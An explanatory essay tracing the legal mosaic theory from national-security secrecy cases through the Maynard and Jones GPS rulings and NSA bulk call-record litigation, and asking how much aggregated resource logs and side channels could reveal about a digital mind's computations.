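# The mosaic theory and digital minds: what aggregated resource and metadata records reveal about thought

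## What the mosaic theory says and what records a computing mind leaves

The mosaic theory is the claim that a collection of records can invade privacy even when no single record in it does. *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (Tokson, 2020) gives the example of police who might need a warrant to track a car for three months, even if they would not need one to track it for three minutes. Any passerby could see a single trip on public roads, but three months of trips show things no passerby knows, such as where the driver sleeps and which doctor the driver visits.

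American courts have argued over the theory mostly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In this legal sense, a "search" is a government intrusion on a protected interest. The definition matters because a search generally requires a warrant.

The same problem comes up for digital minds. A digital mind is a mind that runs as a computation on hardware. It could be an AI system or an emulated brain, which is software that copies the workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as it would. Whoever runs the hardware will have records of the processor time, memory, power and network traffic the computation used, if only for billing. No single resource log is a transcript, and whether enough of them together would come close to one is partly a legal question, which is older, and partly an experimental one.

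### An argument for secrecy becomes an argument for privacy

The mosaic theory began as a defense of official secrets. The image of the mosaic appears in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Twenty-seven people and organizations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and other federal agencies. They alleged that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The agency's computers had scanned traffic against watchlists that, over time, held the names of about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs asked only whether the NSA had acquired their messages, and argued that the answer would not reveal which circuits the agency monitored, or how.

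Judge Robb, writing for the court, called this naive. Suppose a foreign government has exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs and knows which circuit carried each exchange. If the answer is yes for the plaintiffs on one circuit and no for those on another, it has a good idea of where the NSA was listening. Robb wrote that intelligence work is "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger business. He also quoted a 1972 decision, *United States v. Marchetti*: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view of the scene. The government was allowed to keep its secret, and the plaintiffs, who believed it had spied on them, lost.

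The argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court seven years later in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, a CIA program of research into controlling human behavior that involved at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers. Two requesters asked for their names under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the statute that opens federal records to the public. The CIA named 59 institutions but withheld 21, along with the names of all the researchers. It argued that someone who knew the field could work out from a university's name who must have done the research there. The Department of Justice argued in its brief that the CIA's director had to withhold even "apparently innocuous information" if a hostile service could infer a source from it. The Court agreed and gave its own example of a CIA subscription to an obscure Eastern European technical journal. Anyone may buy the journal,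 but the fact that the CIA reads it could show an adversary what the agency is looking into.

Neither court demanded much proof that the inference would work. The judges in *Halkin* only had to find a "reasonable danger" of exposure. In *Sims* the justices deferred heavily to the director's judgment, and remarked that merely explaining why an item must stay secret might help a foreign service. That may well be true, but without an explanation an outsider can't test the agency's claim. Pozen (2005) makes this complaint in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, the first detailed study of the theory. Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but finds that agencies, which pressed it harder after September 11, 2001, had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse.

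According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, FBI director William Webster published an article in 1982 about a test of the theory called "Operation Mosaic". Webster found that harmless-looking FOIA releases could expose sensitive sources and investigations when someone combined them with records from another release or with what they already knew. This is thin evidence. The researcher Ryan Shapiro was still suing for the FBI's files on the operation in 2019, when the court ruled that the bureau had not adequately explained why certain files were irrelevant or gone.

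Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, distinguishes the uncontroversial observation that small items can become significant in combination from the controversial use of that observation to justify action. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, found that the government invoked the theory to keep information from the public, which limits what outsiders can piece together. The government also invoked it to defeat court petitions from "war on terror" detainees who were challenging their imprisonment. This second use expands what the government may conclude from its own pieces of information.

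The turn toward privacy started within the freedom-of-information cases. *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012) recounts a 1989 case in which the Supreme Court let the FBI refuse to release rap sheets, its compiled lists of individuals' criminal convictions. Each entry was already public in some courthouse or police station, but the Court saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The government was still withholding records, but now it was doing so to protect someone else's privacy.

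The D.C. Circuit took the last step in 2010, in *United States v. Maynard*, when it held that four weeks of GPS tracking amounted to a search. In a passage quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, the judges likened their reasoning to the theory "often invoked by the Government" in national security cases, and cited *Sims*. American police now had the foreign analyst's broad view of the scene, and a citizen, rather than the government, had something to hide.

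### What to add up, and where to draw the line

"Putting records together" can mean two things. One is gathering more records of the same kind over time, such as three months of car tracking instead of three minutes, which reveals habits and departures from them. The other is linking records of different kinds. In *Sims*, one university's name combined with some knowledge of who worked there might have identified the researchers, while a thousand more university names would not have. The inference in *Halkin* needed both operations, since the foreign government would collect a series of yes-or-no answers and then match them to its own knowledge of the circuits.

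A limit on how long anyone may collect or keep a record restrains the accumulation of one kind of record over time, but does little to prevent different kinds from being combined. In *Vehicular GPS Surveillance*, a 2012 law journal note, Peterson proposed letting police track a car without a warrant, on reasonable suspicion, for at most two weeks. This would limit the pattern police could build from the car's movements, but it wouldn't stop an officer from combining two weeks of car locations with two weeks of bank records. Kerr writes that any court adopting the mosaic theory would have to decide, among other questions, whether and how to group different methods of surveillance.

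People also disagree about when the invasion happens. On what can be called the threshold reading, privacy is invaded only once enough records have accumulated, so three months of tracking is a search, three minutes is not, and the line falls somewhere between. On the rival per-record reading, some kinds of record are private from the first item. Kerr, who wants courts to reject the mosaic theory, prefers something close to this. He argues that if new technology calls for more protection, courts should rule that certain steps are always searches. His model is *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the Supreme Court treated the wiretap of a public telephone booth as a search without asking how many calls the agents had heard.

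The threshold reading follows the harm more closely but requires someone to set a number. The per-record reading instead requires someone to decide which kinds of record to protect, and the best reason for protecting a kind may well be what its records show in bulk, so the two readings can agree about many cases. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police had obtained location data covering about two hours around a robbery, and the Court held that acquiring it was a search. That result fits the per-record reading more easily. But Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, or about sixty times in two hours, so a supporter of the threshold reading could reply that the threshold is just very low.

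### The records, from coarse to fine

Lawyers usually sort records into content and metadata. Content is what someone said, and metadata is when, where, with whom, for how long and how much. This distinction has never reliably separated what is private from what is not. Justice Stewart, dissenting in a 1979 case about a device that logged dialed telephone numbers, objected that the numbers alone could reveal "the most intimate details of a person's life" (quoted in Peterson). For a digital mind, the content is its input, its output and the numbers it calculates in between, while its resource logs are metadata.

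These records differ greatly in how much information they could hold. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and a record that can take any of *N* values carries at most log₂ *N* bits. The 27 plaintiffs in *Halkin* were asking for at most 27 bits, assuming one yes-or-no answer each, enough to distinguish about 134 million patterns of monitoring. The table applies the same formula to five records that a computation might leave over a 30-day month. The resolutions are invented for illustration, and real equipment varies widely.

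| Record | Illustrative resolution | Most it could carry in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly bill | One figure, in whole dollars, up to $1 million | 20 bits |
| Processor and memory use | Two whole percentages every hour | 9,600 bits |
| Power draw | One reading a second, 1,024 levels | 26 million bits |
| Network timing | 20 packets a second, each gap sorted into 1,024 lengths | 520 million bits |
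| Per-chip activity | 1,000 readings a second from each of 8 chips, 256 levels | 170 billion bits |

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, identifying an arbitrary one takes about 17 bits. The bill therefore holds enough information to identify roughly one token. A month of hourly processor and memory figures holds enough for fewer than 600, about a page of text, while a busy model might write millions of tokens in that time. The hourly log contains too little information for any method to reconstruct a month of arbitrary writing.

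These are only upper limits, and they mislead in both directions. Most of the variation in a real power reading comes from temperature, other programs and noise, so the useful information falls far below the maximum. But an observer who already knows a lot needs very little. If the only open question is which of two prepared statements a system sent, one bit settles the exact wording, and the size of the message might supply it. *Marchetti* made the same point about the well-informed analyst, for whom the value of an item depends on what the analyst already has.

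The fine-grained records often carry information about content because of side channels. A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as its timing, that depends on the data processed. The textbook case is a password checker that compares a guess with the true password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake. A guess with a correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can only time the checker can therefore try all 26 possibilities for the first letter, keep the slowest, and repeat the process for each remaining letter. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 208 guesses, whereas blind guessing could take about 209 billion.

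Few computations reveal their content as directly as that, so researchers generally use a decoder, a statistical model that learns from records with known content to infer the content of other records. They run the system on texts they have chosen, log its timing or power draw, train the decoder on the matched pairs, and test it on records whose text they have held back. Anyone who can run a copy of the same system can make many such pairs. Because the experimenters know the true text, they can also measure how often the decoder is right, a check that was missing in *Halkin* and *Sims*.

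### Topic, wording and attitude

"Revealing a thought" can mean at least three things, and a record that reveals one may reveal little about the others. Suppose a digital mind has the thought that a certain bridge will collapse. An observer might learn the thought's topic (bridges, or that particular bridge), its wording, or the mind's attitude toward it, such as whether the mind believed that the bridge would collapse, doubted it, or was imagining it for a novel.

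Topic takes the least information to identify. Choosing one topic from a list of a thousand takes about ten bits, so even coarse logs may hold enough information to reveal it. Disclosing the topic alone can clearly do damage, and topics were mostly what the government was protecting in the secrecy cases. The judges in *Halkin* worried that foreign governments could work out the "focus and concerns" of American intelligence, and the journal subscription in *Sims* would have exposed a subject of interest without disclosing any of the text of a CIA report.

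Recovering the wording usually takes far more evidence, but wording doesn't settle attitude. The sentence "the bridge will collapse" is the same string of tokens in an engineer's warning and in a thriller. The grades also don't follow a strict order. A log might conceivably show that a system went back over something repeatedly, which would be some evidence of doubt, without showing what the doubt was about. For people, attitude often matters most, since someone who intends a robbery, rather than just imagining one, may be on the way to a crime.

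The experiments on language models reach the first two grades for text, either a user's question or the model's reply. That text can stand in for thought only under certain assumptions, chiefly that the words reflect what the system was working out and that working it out was thinking. The first assumption can fail in ordinary use, because a model can reach an answer through steps it never writes down and can write sentences that played no part in reaching it.

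## Four weeks of GPS tracking and the dispute over adding records together

*Maynard*, the 2010 case that brought the mosaic theory into search law, began as a drug investigation. Antoine Jones owned a nightclub in Washington, D.C., and Lawrence Maynard managed it. In 2004 a task force of FBI agents and city police began to suspect the two of running a cocaine ring. Kerr recounts that the investigators tapped phones, obtained text messages, used informants and pointed a camera at the nightclub's front door. They still had to connect Jones to the drugs, which leaders of such rings usually keep well away from.

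Investigators got a warrant to put a GPS device on the Jeep that Jones drove. The warrant required them to install it within ten days and in the District of Columbia. They installed it on the eleventh day, in a Maryland parking lot, so they tracked the car without a valid warrant. For 28 days the device located the Jeep to within 50 to 100 feet and reported its position every seven seconds while it was moving, producing more than 2,000 pages of data. The log showed Jones visiting a house in Fort Washington, Maryland, where police later found 97 kilograms of cocaine, a kilogram of crack and $850,000 in cash. The trial judge excluded the readings that placed the car in Jones's garage and let the jury see the rest. The first jury could not agree on the conspiracy charge, but a second convicted Jones, and he received a life sentence.

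Prosecutors also matched the GPS log to Jones's phone records, as Judge Douglas Ginsburg described in the appeals court's opinion (Ginsburg (2010), in *USA v. Lawrence Maynard*). Jones would say on the phone that he was ten minutes away, and the log would show the Jeep arriving at the house. The case against Jones thus depended both on gathering location records over time and on linking them to phone records, but the court's legal reasoning dealt almost entirely with the gathering of location records.

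### Why a month differs from a trip

Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, police conduct is a search if it defeats an expectation of privacy that a person actually holds and society accepts as reasonable. The government argued that the Supreme Court had already applied this test to car tracking in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a radio beeper in a container of chemicals and followed it for about 100 miles, from Minneapolis to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in traveling from one place to another. Kerr noted on the day of the *Maynard* decision that three federal appeals courts had since ruled that GPS tracking was not a search either. His post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment*, gave the theory its name in this setting.

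Ginsburg read *Knotts* more narrowly. The justices had left open the question of round-the-clock surveillance, which they called a "dragnet" practice. The government took "dragnet" to mean surveillance of many people at once, but the justices were responding to a brief that had warned of 24-hour surveillance of "any citizen", so the question also applied to surveillance of one person.

That left the court free to ask whether Jones had exposed a month of movements to the public. The government argued that he had, because officers could lawfully have followed the Jeep everywhere. Ginsburg thought the answer depended on what a person can expect others to actually do. Bus passengers expect others to move their bags in the overhead rack but not to squeeze them to find out what is inside, and the Supreme Court had held that a Border Patrol agent who did so had conducted a search. A stranger might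 see one of Jones's trips, but the chance of the same stranger seeing all of them was "essentially nil".

The court also argued that a whole month of movements reveals more than a single trip does. Ginsburg called this a difference in kind, between "a day in the life" and "a way of life". An observer can learn things from repeated visits to a church, a gym, a bar or a bookie, or from the absence of any such visits, that one visit would not reveal. A trip to a gynecologist reveals little on its own, but it takes on a different meaning if a trip to a baby supply store follows a few weeks later. Someone with the full log could work out whether the driver was a heavy drinker, an unfaithful husband or a medical patient, and could learn all such facts together.

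The absent visits are the best evidence for that claim, because only a long log with few gaps can show that a person never goes to church. Repeated visits are weaker evidence, since each one could be said to add a little to what the observer knows, which would make the difference one of degree.

The two arguments don't always support the same conclusion. Suppose a driver goes only to work and back for a month. No stranger is likely to witness every trip, but the complete log would reveal very little. A single visit to an abortion clinic is visible to anyone on the sidewalk but may reveal a great deal. In Jones's case, the full record was both unlikely to be observed and revealing, so the court never had to choose between the two arguments.

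The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether following a suspect for a month with human officers would be a search. It observed that a week of continuous surveillance takes several officers, while another week of GPS costs almost nothing. One of the agents had testified that "physical surveillance is actually hard, you know." But a team of officers who managed it would learn the same things about Jones, which is a little awkward for the court's reasoning. Judge Ginsburg answered that the means matter in search law. For example, an undercover agent may record a conversation without a warrant, but police need one to wiretap it. When the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in November 2010, the original panel repeated that it had not decided the question of visual surveillance. Four judges dissented, including Brett Kavanaugh, who suggested that attaching the device to the car might itself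 have been the search.

### Nine votes for Jones and two theories

The Supreme Court took up Kavanaugh's suggestion in *United States v. Jones* (2012). The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Jones* (2012) explains that all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search but disagreed about what made it one. Justice Scalia, writing for a majority of five, reasoned that it was a search because the police had physically intruded on a car, one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment protects by name, to get information. The length of the tracking hardly matters on this reasoning, since the intrusion was complete once the officers had attached the device and begun to use it. The reasoning also offers little guidance for cars or phones with built-in GPS.

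Justice Alito, joined by Justices Breyer, Kagan and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, rejected the trespass theory as a return to 18th-century tort law. He would have asked whether the monitoring itself violated Jones's reasonable expectations of privacy. He thought short-term tracking did not, so *Knotts* could stand. But for most offenses, people had assumed that the police would not, and mostly could not, log a car's every movement for a very long time. Alito did not say exactly when the tracking of Jones became a search, but he wrote that the line was "surely crossed before the 4-week mark". He also suggested that expectations might differ for an "extraordinary" offense.

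Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion and also agreed with Alito that long-term monitoring was a search, giving each theory its fifth vote. She would ask whether people reasonably expect the government to record and aggregate their movements in a way that lets it learn their politics, religion and sexual habits "more or less at will".

Kerr says that Alito's test is about surprise and Sotomayor's is about the government's power to learn private things. The tests could lead to different results. Alito's depends on how police have investigated a given crime in the past, so the same four weeks of tracking might be a search of a suspected drug dealer but not of a suspected terrorist, while Sotomayor's doesn't depend on the crime. The results could also differ if police openly tracked every car for a decade, because people would stop being surprised but the government could still learn private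 things about them. Sotomayor's test might also become harder to meet in that case, though, because she wrote of what people "reasonably expect."

Both justices thought the cost of surveillance mattered. Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy had been practical, since following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. Sotomayor worried that cheap, secret tracking avoids the usual checks on police, limited budgets and public hostility.

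Justice Sotomayor's support for the mosaic theory is less clear than the usual count of five votes suggests. She wrote of privacy in "the sum" of a person's movements, but her examples were trips to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, an AIDS treatment center and a criminal defense lawyer. Each trip reveals something on its own, so the examples fit the per-record reading at least as well as the threshold reading.

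None of the justices decided whether police would need a warrant in future cases, because the government had failed to preserve its argument that they would not. The ruling still led the FBI to switch off about 3,000 GPS devices, according to Arcila (2012), in *GPS Tracking out of Fourth Amendment Dead Ends*, and the agency reportedly had to ask courts for permission to turn some back on briefly so that agents could find them. Prosecutors set out to retry Jones with four months of phone location records, which they had obtained without touching the car.

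### Kerr's objections and the replies

Kerr thinks the concurring justices were reasonable to try to restore a balance that technology had upset, but that their method raises questions courts cannot answer coherently. Some replies are older than his article, including one by Sanchez of the Cato Institute, who responded to Kerr's blog post within days of *Maynard*.

The most basic objection to the mosaic theory is that courts had always judged police work one step at a time. If an officer moves a stereo and then writes down its serial number, a court examines the moving and the writing separately. If neither step is a search, the two together are not a search either. Combining many lawful observations had been good police work, and it was how detectives built up the suspicion they needed for a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, the same practice could violate the Fourth Amendment.

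Sanchez replied with *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police aimed a thermal imager at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Supreme Court called this a search, but it is hard to say which step was the search. The heat was already passing through anyone who walked by, and a single reading of it reveals almost nothing about the rooms inside. A private fact appears only when the camera combines many readings. Sanchez wrote that the thermal image is "in a rather literal sense, a mosaic".

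This seems right about the information but doesn't fully answer Kerr, who points out that even a long search of a house has a start and a finish that officers can recognize at the time. The thermal camera combines its measurements in an instant, when someone decides to use it. Tracking a car becomes a search only on some later day, and nobody can say in advance which day. Still, *Kyllo* shows that judges already accept that measurements that are harmless individually can be invasive together. A power reading from a computer chip is more like the thermal scan in that case than like a month of tracking a car.

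It is also unclear whose expectations count. Most people know little about police methods, and Kerr suspects that much of what they believe comes from television. A hit show could then shrink Fourth Amendment protection by portraying detectives as brilliant and well equipped, or expand it by portraying them as lazy. This is a serious problem for Alito's test but less so for the version in *Maynard*, as an example from Sanchez shows. Bob buys condoms at a pharmacy, has dinner with Alice at a restaurant, and leaves his car outside her house for several hours. Different people witness each step. Alice and Bob can reasonably expect that nobody will piece the evening together, even if they know nothing about the police.

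Kerr's best-known question is how long tracking must last before it becomes a search. If 28 days is a search, is 14 days, or 3.6? It is also unclear how to count the time. If a device switches on for one hour a day over 28 days, it could be said to have tracked the car for 28 days or for 28 hours. If police track a suspect for five days, give up, and come back years later for three more, a court would have to decide whether to add the two periods together. A week of tracking would also reveal far more about a suspect who drives for hours every day than about one who hardly leaves home.

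Sanchez compared this to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. There is no exact answer, but there is also no exact point at which surveillance becomes mass surveillance, which *Knotts* also left for later, and hardly anyone would conclude that the government may therefore watch every public movement of every citizen. A line has to be drawn somewhere, and Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, has tried to draw several in a model statute. As Kerr describes it, the statute separates targeted surveillance in public, targeted requests for data that companies hold, and general surveillance of many people. It sets different requirements for different lengths of time, such as twenty minutes or 48 hours.

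Kerr considers this the closest anyone had come to answering the questions, but notes that it is a proposal for legislators, who may choose an arbitrary number. Judges are supposed to find their answer in the Constitution, though they do sometimes choose numbers. *When Enough Is Enough* (2014), by Bellovin, Hutchins and colleagues, cites *Maryland v. Shatzer*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a suspect who has asked for a lawyer must be out of custody for 14 days before police can question them again. Justice Stevens complained that the majority gave no reason for the figure.

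Even with a number, a court would need to know which methods count toward it. Police can follow a person with GPS, but also with phone records, drones, license plate readers, or officers on foot. Records that don't show location can also build a picture of someone's life, and Kerr mentions lists of email contacts, websites and credit card purchases. Gray and Citron, in *A Shattered Looking Glass*, accept that the quantity of information matters to privacy and that the theory raises serious practical problems. They propose regulating the technologies that make broad, indiscriminate surveillance possible. A court would then ask what a device can do, and would not need to count how much it had collected about one suspect. If the rule applied from the first use, it would be close to the per-record reading, though for reasons that come from the mosaic theory.

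Deciding which records to count together is harder. Suppose the limit is seven days, and police use GPS for six days, phone location for three and a human tail for one. That could count as ten days of surveillance or only six. If state and federal investigators each track the same suspect for five days without telling each other, it is unclear whether to add their days together. Kerr also asks whether a mosaic exists when the government has collected the records but never combined them, or when a private company collected them and the government only analyzed them. *Maynard* gives no rule for any of this, even though prosecutors had won the case by combining two kinds of record. Sanchez's reply about heaps doesn't help either, because it concerns how much to collect, not which records belong together.

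The last set of questions is about what a court should do after a violation. If the limit is seven days and police track a car for ten, should a judge exclude all ten days of evidence or only the last three? Should the judge exclude evidence of a crime that police discovered on day two, when the tracking was not yet a search? Kerr adds that courts often admit evidence when officers have made an honest mistake. It is hard to blame an officer for breaking a vague rule, so such a rule might protect few defendants in practice.

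Supporters had little to say about this. One group of scholars wrote that solving such puzzles "is why we have judges". Kerr is right that this is not an answer. In *Maynard* the court reversed Jones's conviction because of the whole month's log, without trying to sort the days. That is at least a workable rule, though harsh on police who stop tracking just past the limit.

Under Kerr's preferred approach, courts deciding GPS cases could either keep *Knotts* or, if the technology has changed the balance of power enough, overturn it and treat all such tracking as a search from the first minute. Overturning it would mostly spare courts from deciding how much tracking adds up to a search. But police would also need to justify following one container of chemicals for 100 miles, even though few people seem to find that troubling. Some problems would also remain. A warrant must describe the place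 to be searched, for example, and Kerr asks what place that could be when a mosaic covers everywhere a suspect goes. A warrant for a month of tracking would raise much the same question if every reading were a search.

Kerr also fears that a vague constitutional rule would discourage legislators from writing clear ones. Congress passed privacy statutes after the Supreme Court refused to protect bank records and dialed phone numbers. There is little evidence that *Jones* discouraged legislation. Two bills on location tracking appeared to stall in the months after the decision, but Kerr concedes that one can't conclude much from that.

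### A threshold from machine learning

In 2014 three computer scientists and a law professor tried to use data to determine how long is too long for tracking. Bellovin's *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a short post about the work, says they wanted to know whether the mosaic theory has a scientific basis and, if so, at what point a mosaic forms. Their method uses what are in effect decoders, trained to predict people's characteristics from their location and phone records. Bellovin and colleagues propose that a mosaic exists once the records allow predictions above some chosen level of accuracy, and that collecting that much without a warrant would generally be unreasonable.

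This is an answer to the grouping problem. A phone record and a GPS record belong together if combining them improves the prediction, whichever agency collected them.

Part of the evidence is a 2010 study by Song and colleagues, which examined the phone records of 45,000 people and found their movements 93% predictable, although the researchers did not make the predictions. De Montjoye and colleagues found that four points from coarse phone tower data were enough to single out 95% of individuals. Bellovin and colleagues explain why so few suffice, using the example of three people who all walk from Union Square to Washington Square in New York. Their first two points are the same, but if one then goes to the East Village, one to the West Village and one to Little Italy, a third point distinguishes them.

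These results don't help much in setting a limit for a case like Jones's. The four-point result is about identifying the person behind an anonymous trail, but police who put a device on a Jeep already know whose Jeep it is. A trail can also be unique without revealing anything intimate.

A 2012 study by Altshuler and colleagues is more relevant. They measured how the accuracy of predictions from mobile phone data changed as monitoring continued. For some characteristics, accuracy stayed level for a while and then rose sharply. The table lists the rises that Bellovin and colleagues report and compares them with the length of tracking in *Jones*.

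| What the program predicted | When accuracy rose sharply | Reached within 28 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person's partner was | After about 5 days | Yes |
| Whether the person was born in America | Around 20 days | Yes |
| Ethnicity, first rise | After about 5 weeks | No |
| Ethnicity, second rise | After 27 or 28 weeks | No |

Bellovin and colleagues argue that a mosaic forms where the curve bends upward. At that point, the police begin to learn much more from each additional day of tracking, so the bend offers an objective place to draw a line.

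The figures support the general claim that the length of surveillance affects what an observer can infer, but they don't support a single cutoff in days. The earliest and latest rises are more than six months apart. On these numbers, the 28 days in *Jones* would have formed a mosaic about a person's partner but not about the person's own ethnicity. Before setting a cutoff, a court would have to decide on other grounds which facts deserve protection.

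The two definitions can also conflict, since one requires accuracy to pass a chosen level and the other requires it to improve suddenly. If accuracy climbs smoothly to 95%, there is no mosaic by the second definition, although the exposure is much more serious than when accuracy jumps from 40% to 50%. According to the study, only "some (though not all)" of its graphs show sharp rises, so the second definition provides no threshold for the other characteristics.

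The position of a bend may also depend on the program and the data. Better programs will probably need fewer days, and Bellovin and colleagues say that the law should allow for future methods applied to old records. That is sensible, but it means a limit based on this year's graph would already be too generous. A phone goes into buildings with its owner, while a GPS device on a Jeep stays in the parking lot, so five days of phone records may not be equivalent to five days of GPS records from the Jeep.

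The paper acknowledges much of this, saying that where the line falls depends on the details of the investigation and that the science is still developing. Columbia Engineering's publicity piece, *Using Computers to Influence the Law*, carried the bolder claim that a week of observation is enough for a "remarkably full picture" of a person's life. A seven-day limit would come too late to protect the first fact in the table, but well before the rises for the others.

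## Telephone call records collected in bulk

The police who tracked Antoine Jones's Jeep had to log its movements themselves. Telephone companies already log calls to bill their customers and run their networks, so investigators only need the company to hand over the records. For decades, callers had almost no constitutional protection against this disclosure.

A call record contains the calling and receiving numbers, the time and the duration. In *Declaration of Professor Edward W. Felten*, an expert statement for a lawsuit against the NSA, Felten (2013) also describes codes that identify the subscriber and the handset, and a "trunk identifier" that shows how the call traveled through the network. This route can reveal the caller's location. If a call crossed the cable from Hawaii to the mainland, for example, the caller was in Hawaii. The record includes no names and none of the conversation.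 Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, assumes that each record takes up about 50 bytes, or 400 bits, which would be enough for roughly two dozen tokens of text.

### *Smith v. Maryland* and the third-party doctrine

In March 1976 someone robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore. According to The IT Law Wiki's *Smith v. Maryland*, she then began to get threatening and obscene calls from a man who said he was the robber. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith. At their request, and without a warrant, the phone company attached a pen register to Smith's line at its central offices. A pen register records the numbers dialed but not what is said. On March 17 it recorded a call from Smith's home to McDonough's, which helped the police get a warrant to search his home.

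In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held 5–3 that using the pen register was not a search. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, distinguished the case from *Katz*, in which agents had listened to a conversation. A pen register doesn't disclose what the callers said, who they were, or even whether the call went through. He also reasoned that people know they are giving the phone company the numbers they dial and that the company can record them, so Smith took the risk that the company would tell the police.

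Lawyers call the second reason the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. Justice Marshall objected in dissent that the choice was hardly voluntary, since many people could not do without a telephone. The Court had already applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976, and has since limited it for phone location records.

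The first reason holds only if one looks at the pen register in isolation. The device printed only digits, but the police knew McDonough's number, so they could tell from the digits whom Smith had called.

### Five years of nearly everyone's calls

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* published a secret order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The court rules on the government's requests for intelligence surveillance and usually hears only the government's side. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA, every day, its records of all calls within the United States or between the United States and other countries. Felten cites reports that the program also collected records from AT&T and Sprint. Members of Congress said the program had been running since 2006. Assuming about 3 billion American calls a day, Felten estimated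 that the NSA was adding the equivalent of 70 million pages of text to its files daily. The agency kept the records for five years.

The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 law that let it demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It argued that all the records were relevant because analysts needed a complete set to find a suspect's unknown contacts.

*MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) describes how analysts searched the records. They started from a "seed" number for which they had reasonable and articulable suspicion of terrorist activity. They could then retrieve the records of every number in contact with the seed (one hop), every number in contact with those (two hops), and every number in contact with those (three hops). If each phone had been in contact with 100 others and none of the lists overlapped, the third hop would reach 100 × 100 × 100,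 or one million, phones. Real lists do overlap, which lowers the total, but some numbers have far more than 100 contacts. One federal judge gave the example of a Domino's Pizza shop in New York. Everyone who had ordered from the same shop as a suspect would be two hops away.

That judge was Richard Leon, who found in *Klayman v. Obama* in December 2013 that the program probably violated the Fourth Amendment. Leon did not think *Smith* settled the matter, because the police in that case had recorded the numbers one suspect dialed for a few days. The NSA was collecting almost everyone's call records for years, with the phone companies' continuing help, at a time when people used their phones for much more of their lives. Mutchler (2014) notes in a later post, also titled *MetaPhone*, that Leon accepted the view of Felten and other computer scientists that metadata is revealing. Leon also borrowed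 Justice Sotomayor's phrase from *Jones* about the "wealth of detail" that tracking can show about a person's associations.

Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley found the program lawful in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2013), the case for which Felten had written the declaration. He reasoned that callers have no protected interest in their own records, and that they don't gain one when the government also collects the records of millions of others. Only the Supreme Court could overrule *Smith*, and it had not done so in *Jones*. Pauley also pointed to the limits on when analysts could query the database and dismissed the ACLU's warnings about sensitive inferences as a "parade of horribles".

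According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, Pauley did find that the ACLU had standing to bring its constitutional claim, despite the government's argument that nobody's privacy was at stake until someone reviewed the records. That finding is relevant to Kerr's question of whether a mosaic exists before anyone combines the pieces, but it decided only whether the ACLU could sue.

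Pauley used the step-by-step method that Kerr defends. Leon's reasoning is closer to the threshold reading, but the NSA's collection was so large mostly because it covered so many people, whereas all the data in *Maynard* came from one man's car.

Appeals courts never resolved this disagreement. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York issued the first appellate decision on the program, holding that it went far beyond what Congress had authorized in Section 215. The judges reasoned that if every call record in the country was "relevant" to an investigation, the word would hardly limit anything. Because they decided the case on the statute, they did not have to rule on whether the program was constitutional. In August the D.C. Circuit set aside Leon's order because Klayman and the other plaintiffs had not shown that the NSA had their records. They were customers of Verizon Wireless,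 and the leaked order named a different Verizon subsidiary. Like the plaintiffs in *Halkin*, they needed secret information about whom the NSA was monitoring.

By then, Congress had passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The law ended bulk collection in November 2015 and left the records with the phone companies, according to The Verge's *It's easy to mine sensitive data from call records, study shows*. The NSA could ask the companies only for records within two hops of a suspect's number. It ended this replacement program in 2019, after technical problems repeatedly gave it records it was not entitled to.

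In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the federal appeals court in San Francisco also reviewed the old phone records program. Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver, and three other men had been convicted of sending money to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and officials had publicly cited the case as a success for the program. The court held that the program had violated the statute. It said the program may well have violated the Fourth Amendment too, but left that question open because the answer could not change the outcome. The court upheld the convictions because it found that the metadata had not tainted the evidence at trial, and it added that officials' public statements had given a misleading impression of how much the program contributed.

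### Felten on what call patterns disclose

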